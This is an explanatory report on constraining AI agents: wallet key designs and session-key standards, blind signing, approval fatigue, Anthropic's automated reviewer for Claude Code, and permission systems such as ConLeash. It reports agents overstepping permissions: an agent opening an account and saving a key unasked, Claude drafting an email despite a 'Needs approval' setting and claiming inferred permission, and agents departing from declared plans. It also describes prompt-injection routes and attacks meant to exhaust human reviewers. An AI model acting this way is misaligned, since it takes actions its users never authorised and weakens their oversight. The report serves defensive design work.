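The simplest design gives the agent a raw private key. The agent, or anyone who copies the key file, can then sign any payment, limited only by the wallet's balance.

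A provider can instead generate the key in secure hardware, designed so that even the provider's staff can't easily extract it. The agent identifies itself with a separate credential and asks for a signature. The provider's software checks the amount and recipient against a policy, and the hardware signs if the request passes. Coinbase's wallet for agents offers similar protection. A thief who steals the agent's credential can spend only what the policy allows, as long as that credential can't also change the policy. The provider can also freeze the wallet, which nobody can do with Ana's raw key.

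Another design splits the key between two or more parties, who calculate a signature together without assembling the whole key. Suppose Ana's laptop, a provider and a backup each hold one piece, and any two pieces are enough to sign. A thief with one piece can't sign. But if the agent can use the laptop's piece and the provider automatically uses its own, the agent can still spend everything. The split limits the agent only if the provider checks each request before helping to sign it.

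A hardware wallet is a small device with its own screen that stores the private key. The laptop sends it a transaction, the screen shows the details, and the device signs only after a person presses a button. An agent can propose any payment but can't complete one on its own. This doesn't work for a price tracker that buys data at 3 a.m., but it works well for things Ana does once, such as funding a wallet or granting a limited power to spend.

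Smart accounts provide that limited power. An ordinary Ethereum account carries out any transaction signed with its private key. A smart account runs code that can accept Ana's key for everything and a second key, called a session key, only for small payments until a certain date. Dynamic, a wallet company, combines this with split keys by letting a user's wallet, whose key is held in pieces, give the agent's wallet the right to spend up to a cap.

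| Design | Who can sign a payment | What a thief who controls the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Raw key held by the agent | The agent, and anyone with a copy of the key | Everything in the wallet |
| Key in a provider's secure hardware | The hardware, after a request passes the policy | What the policy allows |
| Split key | Any parties with enough pieces between them | Everything, unless another party checks the request |
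| Smart account with a session key | The owner for anything, the agent within its limits | What the session key's limits allow |
| Hardware device | A person who has the device | Nothing, unless the person presses the button |

### The standards behind session keys

Ethereum's developers publish their standards as numbered proposals called EIPs, or ERCs when they concern applications and wallets. Four of these proposals are relevant here, and they are at different stages.

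ERC-4337 covers the route by which a smart account acts:

1. The agent writes a request that contains the account's address, the action and a signature from the session key.
2. A program called a bundler collects such requests and sends them to a shared contract (a program stored on the ledger), the EntryPoint.
3. The EntryPoint calls the account's code, which checks the signature and returns the times between which the request is valid. An end time of zero means no limit.
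4. If the check succeeds, the EntryPoint has the account carry out the action.

Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-4337* lets each account's developer choose which signatures the account accepts. An account can enforce a session key's expiry date by returning it in step 3, but the developer has to write code to enforce a daily cap. Lee reported in August 2026 that the standard had become Final, a status that allows only corrections and clarifications, according to the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site. The limits on session keys are less settled because ERC-4337 doesn't define what permissions mean or how wallets explain them. Lee considers session keys a "narrow but durable" success in products where repeated signing had become the bottleneck.

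Most people with a wallet still have an ordinary account. EIP-7702 lets them attach a smart account's code to it while keeping the same address and balance. Rock'n'Block's *How EIP-7702 Works* dates its activation on Ethereum to 7 May 2025. The code stays attached until the owner replaces or removes it, although Rock'n'Block describes the effect as temporary. OpenZeppelin's *EOA Delegation* lists keys with limited permissions among the uses of EIP-7702.

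The original private key keeps full control, though. If Ana's agent generated that key and then attached code with a $5 daily cap, the agent could ignore the cap by signing with the original key, and so could anyone with a copy of her text file. For the cap to work, the agent must hold only the session key. The draft *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) proposes a way to disable the original key. It acknowledges that some contracts would still accept the disabled key's signatures, including token contracts that let an owner authorize someone else to spend tokens by signing a message.

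ERC-7715 gives an app or agent a standard way to request a limited permission, and ERC-7710 gives it a standard way to use one. Both were drafts in April 2026, although TokenPocket's *EIP-7715 Account with permissions* already offers such permissions to AI agents. In an example in *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), an app asks for an allowance of one ether, Ethereum's currency, for an hour. The wallet displays the request, and the user can accept or reject it. If the user accepts, the app then spends half an ether without asking again.

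*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) defines how an app uses a permission to act through the owner's account. The app sends the permission and the intended action to a contract called the Delegation Manager. The contract checks that the permission is valid, then calls the owner's account to carry out the action. Every account that relies on the same Delegation Manager depends on its code being correct. The draft recommends thorough audits, and its security section ends with the words "Needs discussion".

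Isailovic and colleagues require wallets to enforce permissions correctly, display them clearly and warn users about dangerous ones, but they let each wallet choose its method of enforcement. They also don't set a fixed list of permission types. In their sample of what a wallet might support, the allowance for ordinary tokens, which include digital dollars, has no option for an expiry date.

A request may also allow the wallet to reduce or increase the allowance to suit the user, so an agent can't assume that it received the amount it asked for. In the draft's sample exchange, the reply grants 65,536 times the amount requested, even though the request ruled out adjustments. Both amounts are worth less than ten cents and the mismatch is probably a careless error, but it's a good reason for the wallet to show Ana the final amount.

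A commenter in the *ERC-7715* discussion thread asked how a wallet can be sure it is still dealing with the same app. In the draft proposal, the permission belongs to an address, so whoever controls the key to that address can use it. If someone copies the session key from Ana's assistant, the Delegation Manager will treat the thief as the assistant, which is when the limits on the key matter most.

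### How much Ana can lose

Suppose Ana has $50 in a smart account and grants the price tracker a session key with a cap of $5 a day and an expiry date seven days away. The most she can lose through that key is the smaller of the balance and the daily cap multiplied by the days until expiry:

maximum loss = min(balance, daily cap × days) = min($50, $5 × 7) = $35

The table shows the most a thief could have taken if he copied the key at the start and nobody noticed. Without an expiry date, the loss can reach the full $50 after ten days.

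| What the thief copied | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key to a $50 wallet | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Session key, $5 a day for seven days, $50 account | $5 | $35 | $35 | $35 |
| Session key, $5 a day with no expiry, $50 account | $5 | $35 | $50 | $50 |
| Session key, $5 a day with no expiry, $2,000 account | $5 | $35 | $50 | $150 |

In the last row, the thief could empty the account in 400 days. The expiry date therefore matters more when the session key draws on Ana's main account. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives an example in which an app can spend 10 USDC, a digital dollar, each day for a month. If the account holds enough, that puts about $300 at risk.

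The formula assumes that nobody adds money. If Ana keeps refilling the account, a key with no expiry date can spend $5 a day for as long as she does. The seven-day key can't spend more than $35, even if she adds another $450.

It also assumes that something outside the agent's control enforces the cap. In a smart account, code on the ledger does this, and MetaMask's *Delegation* calls the code that applies such limits "caveat enforcers". If the cap is enforced only by the agent's own program or exists only in Ana's instructions to the model, a thief with the key can ignore it and take all $50 at once.

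The maximum loss can also depend on smaller details. If the $5 daily cap resets at midnight and the key is valid from noon on Monday to noon the next Monday, the key covers parts of eight calendar days, so the maximum is $40. A thief could take $5 just before midnight and another $5 just after. A second session key with the same limits would double the maximum loss, up to the wallet's balance.

Fees may not count towards the cap either. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) puts the cost of sending a token on the main network at about 7.6 cents, based on average fees in April. If an agent stuck in a loop spent its $5 in 500 one-cent payments, it would also spend about $38 on fees, provided the account held enough ether. Fees are usually much lower on networks built for small payments, and a sponsor may cover them, but a cap only on the dollars sent doesn't limit fees.

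### Reading a transaction before signing it

Even with a hardware device, Ana relies on the description on the screen to know what payment or session key she is approving. The instruction to send $50 in USDC is 136 hexadecimal digits long. The first eight, a9059cbb, identify the function "transfer". The next 64 contain the recipient's address, with zeros in front. The last 64 contain the amount, which is 50 million (2faf080 in hexadecimal) because USDC counts in millionths of a dollar. For a token with 18 decimal places, the same digits would mean a tiny fraction of one token.

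If the first eight digits were 095ea7b3 instead, Ana would be giving the recipient permission to take $50 at any later time, rather than paying it immediately. Few people could spot the difference, so pressing the button shows that Ana is present but very little about what she decided.

The industry calls this blind signing. *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement (Bruikman, 2026), attributes billions of dollars in losses to it, including those from the hack of the exchange Bybit. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* puts the Bybit losses at $1.5 billion. Intruders had altered the web page that Bybit's staff used, and the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. Their approval was the last check before the money left, and they had no practical way to see what they were signing.

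An earlier standard, EIP-712, gave messages labelled fields, so a wallet could show an amount and a recipient separately. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls it a step forward but not enough. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining problems: function names are written for developers, a bare integer could be a date or a percentage, and a token amount makes no sense without the token's name and number of decimal places.

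ERC-7730 supplies this information in a separate file, called a descriptor. For a transfer, the wallet checks that the descriptor applies to this contract on this network, then matches the function, looks up the token and fills in the template "Send {value} to {to}". Ana would read "Send 50 USDC to", followed by an address or a name from a source her wallet trusts. The descriptor changes neither the contract nor the transaction, so developers can write one for a contract that is already in use. Ledger's hardware devices show the text on their own screens, where an agent running on the laptop can't reword it.

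Anyone can contribute descriptors to a public registry maintained by the Ethereum Foundation. Independent reviewers vouch for entries, and each wallet chooses which sources to trust. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* says that covering millions of contracts is hard. The standard was still a draft in November 2026, and all its text is expected to be in English.

A readable message can also mislead. Castillo and colleagues describe a worthless token with the same name as USDT, a well-known digital dollar, and a token whose name contains "to vitalik.eth", so that a payment to a stranger appears to go to someone famous. They require wallets to warn users about anything the wallet can't verify, and recommend showing the full address beside any name.

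Even if the message is accurate, Ana can't tell from it whether the address belongs to her data service. She would have to compare the address with one from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the service's payment page on her phone. She can do that for a single transfer of $50, but not for hundreds of small payments at night. For those, the only message she will read is the one granting the session key, so it needs to show the recipient, the cap and the expiry date in words she can check.

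## Whether people notice what they approve

Even if a wallet shows the recipient, the cap and the expiry date in plain words, Ana may press the button without reading them, especially after pressing similar buttons forty times that afternoon. Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that a person sees repeatedly. It differs from misunderstanding because Ana may know what a private key is and still overlook the mention of one in this request.

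The approval rate is the share of all requests that people approve, and the detection rate is the share of dangerous requests that they refuse. Suppose Ana gets 100 requests, two of them dangerous, and refuses three, including one of the dangerous ones. Her approval rate is 97% and her detection rate is 50%. A host can calculate the approval rate from its own records, but somebody has to work out which requests were dangerous to get the detection rate.

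### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Around 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. Of the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed.

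Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect other users by posting reviews of suspicious apps. Other users can't warn Ana about her agent's command, because the agent has just written it and none of them has seen it.

Browser warnings worked much better. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) used records of more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing, and a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser couldn't verify a connection's security, Firefox users continued past a third of the warnings, but Bitdefender quotes a figure of 70.2% for Chrome.

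Design probably explains part of that gap. According to TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings*, Chrome users could dismiss the warning with one click, while Firefox required three and showed a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted". The researchers allowed for other causes too, and the two browsers may have attracted different people. A browser shows these warnings only when something looks wrong, whereas an agent's host may show a prompt for every command.

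### A dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) compares people with an automated reviewer, a second language model that checks an agent's actions before the host runs them. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command would not have run even if the tester had approved it.

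Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused just six that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from these counts by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
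| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a person check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). To stop those six extra commands, people would also have had to answer requests about all the harmless ones.

People refused six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%). The commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to recognise too.

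A person who can overrule the reviewer could do a lot of damage. If the testers had given the same answers to the commands the reviewer blocked, 800 of the 937 would have run. People would probably check a command more carefully if they knew the reviewer had blocked it, but the experiment didn't test this.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people over time. Testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

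Habituation during the session can't explain most of the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143. Some may have already developed a habit of approving requests in their ordinary work, while others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test environment.

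*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, treats the effect of session length as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It also proposes that developers who watch an agent's output, and interrupt when necessary, review its requests less closely. Watching the output instead could be a sensible use of attention when an agent is slowly rewriting a program, but it wouldn't help Ana with a sign-up, which is over after one web request.

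A host that asks for approval more often can be less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system's routine requests use up the attention needed to catch a dangerous one, though most people would call that system safer. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out. For example, a malicious web page might get Ana's agent to make forty harmless requests before a harmful one.

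### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the article that announced the product as the default. It also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it advertises in the same article that business customers who use automatic review produce about 25% more code contributions. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the article doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer rejected harmless commands in this experiment.

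An earlier test makes that explanation unlikely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff.

The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer would probably take more care over a command that could delete her own work. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual.

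For Ana, the biggest limit is that none of the reported results concern signing up for services or creating keys. The testers faced commands that were clearly dangerous. A request to open an account looks like any other web request, and one user may want it while another would never allow it. Neither the 13.6% nor the 89% should be used as an estimate for that decision.

A smaller experiment, with different people and a different kind of question, found a much higher detection rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 US residents from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions in a scripted day of email and travel. Each request described the action in plain language. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, and participants refused these 59.6% of the time. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant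 announce publicly that the user was travelling, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. But 30 let it phone the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't call for either.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They had just answered questions about similar actions, and they then answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which overreached. No real money or accounts were involved. Someone who sees one unwanted request a month would probably do worse than 59.6%. Still, the result suggests that ordinary people can judge a request about money or privacy when they understand it.

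Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in experience or type of work. The sample also includes only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data.

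The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts the main conclusion, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that automatic review is better than constantly asking people for approval (Willison, 2026). He objects that the reviewer would still have allowed the other 11% of dangerous commands. This counts against treating either check as sufficient, though it doesn't favour going back to manual approval, since the testers let through 86%. If an agent attempted 100 such commands over a year, the reviewer would allow about 11, and one might be enough to empty an account.

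Willison worries more about planted instructions than about accidents. He imagines an agent finding an instruction in a software package's documentation to run a small helper program before testing. The program actually copies the user's data to a stranger. He doesn't see how any reviewer could catch that. He recommends keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Limiting a wallet to $50 is the same idea applied to money.

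He also asks for more independent evidence on planted instructions. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards switched off. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resisted those attacks, but it provides very little evidence about the reviewer.

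### What a 97% approval rate proves

In the same article, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. (Its earlier article gave an approval rate of 93%.) Anthropic infers that many users click through requests by reflex. Someone could extend this into an argument for abolishing the requests altogether:

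1. Users approve 97% of requests.
2. People who read the requests would refuse more than 3% of them.
3. So most requests go unread.
4. An unread request protects nobody, so the host may as well stop asking.

Premise 2 is unsupported, because how many requests a careful reader would refuse depends on how many deserve it. Here are four people who each answer 1,000 requests and approve 970 of them:

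| | Dangerous requests | Dangerous ones refused | Safe ones refused | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Careful but fussy reader | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Inattentive reader | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Reader of a very dangerous agent's requests | 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% |

The approval rate is 97% in every row, while the detection rate runs from nothing to perfect. The general relation is:

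refusal rate = (dangerous share × detection rate) + (safe share × share of safe requests refused)

If people refuse 3% of requests, the share of dangerous requests they catch can't be higher than 3% divided by the share of all requests that are dangerous. If a fifth of requests were dangerous, people would catch at most 15% of them, and a 97% approval rate would be alarming. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, which seems closer to ordinary programming work, people could approve 97% of requests whether they caught all of the dangerous ones or none of them.

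A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve without checking. The automated reviewer lets through 99.6% of harmless actions, so it probably approves more than people do on ordinary work, but nobody concludes from this that it checks nothing. Yan's participants approved only about 73% of all requests, largely because so many of the requests overreached. If only one request in a hundred had overreached, the same habits would have led them to approve about 94% of all requests while still refusing 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

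The figure for plans also doesn't show that people detect danger in them, since a user can reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" when she wants a different design or has thought of something to add. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything, but it can't be compared directly with the 3%.

A high approval rate doesn't show that users are happy with their agents. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The rate also leaves out requests that users have switched off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either skipped all requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and they would presumably have approved most of those commands.

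Compared with the 97%, the 13.6% is much better evidence that approval requests for shell commands protect people poorly, because the experimenters chose which requests were dangerous. But it measures protection only against actions that nearly everyone would refuse. When the host asks Ana whether to open an account, the decision also depends on whether she wants to deal with that company at all. Only she knows whether she does, however good the reviewer is at spotting danger.

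### How the automated reviewer decides

The box with four choices that appears when Claude Code wants to run a command belongs to what Anthropic now calls manual mode. In auto mode, the host handles each action in this order:

1. It applies any fixed rules the user has set to allow an action, refuse it or ask about it. It suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any program.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from certain protected files.
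3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could mislead it into a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which could contain instructions planted by a hostile web page. But this also means it can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

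Anthropic describes a review with two stages. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews it again, reasoning step by step. On ordinary work, the second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Because the set is small, 17% is only about nine misses.

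In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this to cover overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Ana's agent makes the same mistake as the reviewer when it treats a request for a price tracker as permission to open an account.

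Under the rules in Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to allow a blocked action must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. A prohibition needs less detail. If Ana types "don't sign up for anything", the reviewer should block sign-ups even where its ordinary rules would permit them. In auto mode, her instruction therefore restricts what the host will run as well as what the model attempts. However, the restriction can be lost, because the host shortens long conversations and may drop her message.

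The reviewer does much worse when the user's wishes are unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on 128 requests that made the aim clear but not the permitted targets or the acceptable risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. This was partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the reviewer. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

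Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and see no contradiction between their results and Anthropic's 17%. Their test is from April, so it doesn't measure the version Anthropic made the default in August. Still, "build me a price tracker" is more like their requests than like a session interrupted by an obviously dangerous command.

The reviewer would probably block Ana's sign-up if it detected the sign-up, because Anthropic's rules cover sending data to a service that the user never specified. The saved API key is more likely to get through. The rules also cover printing a live credential into a file, and the reviewer could apply that rule to a shell command that saves the key. But if the agent uses the ordinary editing tool to save the key in an unprotected file in the project folder, the edit never reaches the reviewer.

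### When the decision returns to the user

When the reviewer blocks an action, the user usually isn't asked about it. The host reports the refusal to the agent, which looks for another way to do the job. After a refused sign-up, it might read the shops' public pages instead, which would suit Ana well, or it might try a different data service. Ana gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list so that the agent can try it again.

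The host starts asking the user again after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total. Once the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If a program is running the agent and there is no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't run. The agent itself also asks less, because auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

Some requests still go straight to the user. If she has set a rule to ask about a kind of action, the host asks her. The developer of an outside tool can also mark the tool as needing the user's own answer, and then neither the reviewer nor an ordinary "allow" rule can answer for her. A company that offered sign-ups through such a tool could mark it this way to make sure Ana sees the request.

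Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan also tested 44 people with a model that handled eight of the 18 actions itself and asked them about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46.1% of those seven requests, slightly more than the people who had to answer all 18. The session lasted only a few minutes, though, so fatigue had little time to develop.

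On 14 August 2026, Claude Code began starting new sessions in auto mode for individual subscribers and small teams. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the default on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that from the following week auto mode would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

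The August figures are for Claude Code only. Many people who use the other apps aren't programmers, and they will want help with email, documents and purchases rather than shell commands. They resemble Yan's participants more than Anthropic's testers, so they might refuse far more than 13.6% of unwanted actions if an app described those actions plainly. Automatic review may still protect these users better, but the experiment with 1,053 testers doesn't establish that. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

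## How much one approval should cover

A host can also reduce the number of requests by letting one approval cover several actions. If Ana approves opening an account with a data service, the host could apply her approval to that registration only, to all registrations, or to everything the agent said it would do for the price tracker.

A single-use approval covers one act. A bounded approval covers any number of acts within stated limits, such as one company, one project and an end date. A standing rule sets one response (allow, ask or never) for a class of future acts. Approval of a plan covers the steps the agent lists before it starts work.

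Most products combine single-use approvals with a button that creates a standing rule. Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen paused to ask for approval, usually of a single command or tool call, and the most common additional option was a button such as "always allow". Each click lets the agent do more without asking. Wang and colleagues found no product that systematically narrows these permissions again.

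### Ana's account, key and wallet

A single-use approval suits the sign-up because Ana decides about one company at a time, but the host has to define "one use" sensibly. Registering through auth.md takes several web requests, so an approval for one request would stop the agent halfway. An approval for "requests like this one" would be too broad, because an agent that got no reply could retry and open a second account.

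A single-use approval limits how often the agent acts, but not how long the result lasts. If Ana lets the agent save an API key once, the key may still work years later. Approving a single $50 transfer to a new wallet is safer because she can lose at most $50.

Ana can use a bounded approval to limit the result as well. She could allow free accounts with either of two named companies, under her usual email address, until Friday. She could also limit the stored key to the price tracker and set an end date. For the wallet, a session key with a spending cap and an expiry date is already a bounded approval. But someone has to choose these limits, and Ana may not know in advance which companies collect the prices she needs.

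A standing rule, such as "never open accounts" or "always allow sign-ups", is quicker to write, but it can outlast the reason for it. Ana might allow all sign-ups while she compares ten data services, forget the rule, and find a year later that her agent has registered her with a travel agency. Deleting a rule may not remove the access, either. In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, permissions can overlap, and access remains as long as one of them still covers it. If Ana has allowed her agent to sign up with a particular data service and also with any data service, it can still sign up with that service after she deletes the first permission.

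Approving a whole plan lets Ana see how the steps fit together. Suppose the agent lists four steps: open an account with a named service, save its key, put $50 in a new wallet to pay for requests, and build the page. Ana might accept an account but not a service that needs a wallet, and she can choose another service before the agent has done anything. If the agent asked only before each step, the account would already exist when she learned about the wallet.

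Agents don't always follow their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap", and adds that even an agent that follows its plan can fail if the plan doesn't suit the task. Users of Devin, a programming agent, approve its plan and later the resulting code changes. The second check works because users can review code changes before accepting them, whereas a sign-up takes effect when the service receives it.

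Ana's approval of a plan should therefore cover the registration only if the plan names the company and lists what the agent will send. If that company's service is down, the host should ask her again before the agent tries another company. After interviews and a survey, Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan.

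### How a wish becomes a rule

Suppose Ana doesn't want her assistant to give her email address to companies she has never dealt with. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish three stages between a wish like this and its effect on an agent:

1. **Specification.** The user expresses the wish. Depending on the system, she types a sentence, picks "always", "once" or "never" from a menu, labels her data as private, or writes a formal rule.
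2. **Derivation.** The system turns her wish into the policy it will apply. A menu choice can become the policy unchanged. A sentence needs interpreting, often by a language model, which would have to decide whether Ana has "dealt with" a company that once sent her a newsletter.
3. **Enforcement.** The system checks the agent's actions against the policy. Ordinary program code gives the same answer to the same request every time, but a language model may not. The system can also leave the check to the user by asking her, or simply trust the agent to comply.

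A rule can fail at any of these stages. If the model misreads Ana's sentence, perfect enforcement will reliably block the wrong companies.

In July 2026, Michael and Roesner reported on 21 proposals from researchers and developers. Twelve were designed to save the user work, eleven defined their policies formally, and twelve enforced their policies deterministically, without leaving the decision to a language model. None fully achieved all three, and none came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

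Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two others used each yes or no to update their policies, and users could not prevent or undo the update. If Ana approved one sign-up in a hurry, such a system could treat that answer as her general view.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode controlled a remote browser that had no permission settings, so it could use Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required. Codex users could switch on an automated reviewer, but only for all tools in a session at once.

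Revoking permissions was difficult in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the permissions from earlier ones, but when the user reopened an old session, it still had permission to delete files in a folder. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent fixes were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

The Claude chatbot had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking even though that tool was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

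They had asked for an email, and a draft does little harm. But someone who selects "Needs approval" expects the host to ask, whatever the model infers. Ana's agent defended the sign-up with the same explanation Claude gave, that asking for a result authorizes the steps towards it. If a registration tool worked the same way, Ana could choose the most cautious setting short of a ban and still learn about an account only after it had been created.

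Michael and Roesner could not inspect the companies' code, and their tests reflect the products at one point in time. These products change quickly. For example, automatic review became the default in Claude Code about two months later.

### How ConLeash compares a call with earlier approvals

ConLeash is a program that runs between the host and its tools and makes bounded approvals easier to give. It dates from May 2026, and Michael and Roesner's survey doesn't include it. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe how it handles a tool call:

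1. It summarises the call as a boundary with four parts: the input (where the data comes from), the destination, the sensitivity of the data, and the effect, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program.
2. It compares this boundary with those the user has already approved. The call runs without a prompt only if all four parts lie inside the same approved boundary.
3. If no approved boundary contains the call, ConLeash asks the user and offers several widths, for example this file, this folder, or everything below the folder. If she chooses "always allow", her choice becomes a new approved boundary.

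"Inside" has a definition for each part. One file lies inside its folder, and the folder lies inside the whole computer. Permission to read and write includes permission to read. In symbols, with *i* for input, *o* for destination, *s* for sensitivity and *e* for effect, a call fits an approval when

*i* ⊑ *i′* and *o* ⊑ *o′* and *s* ⊑ *s′* and *e* ⊑ *e′*

where ⊑ means "lies inside or equals" and the marked letters belong to the approval. One mismatch is enough to stop the call.

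Users can also write "never" rules in ordinary language. ConLeash translates these into formal rules that override every approval.

Suppose Ana has allowed her agent to send product lists from the price tracker's folder to a service at api.prices.example. She has also marked the settings file in that folder, which contains her email address, as sensitive. The agent then makes two calls, the first of which sends a list of cameras to the same service. The second takes her email address from the settings file and registers her with another service, api.reviews.example.

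| Part | Ana's approval | Sending the camera list | Registering with the second service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Files in the tracker's folder | Inside | Inside |
| Destination | Outside internet, only api.prices.example | Inside | Outside, because the address differs |
| Sensitivity | Ordinary data | Inside | Outside, because the settings file is sensitive |
| Effect | Writing, which includes sending data | Inside | Inside |
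| Result | | Runs without a prompt | Doesn't pass; ConLeash asks Ana |

If Ana had also written "never send my email address to outside services", ConLeash would refuse the registration without asking.

The named address matters here because ConLeash's basic categories treat the whole public internet as one destination. If Ana had approved writing to "outside services" in general, and neither she nor ConLeash's model had labelled the settings file as sensitive, all four parts would match, and the registration would run under an approval she gave for product lists.

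ConLeash has other weaknesses for Ana's purposes. Its list of effects doesn't include opening an account or accepting terms, so it would treat registering with api.prices.example like any other request that sends data there. It can't express time limits such as "until 6 November". The conditions that Li and colleagues list also don't include a running total of payments, so the wallet would still have to enforce its own spending cap.

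### The tests of ConLeash

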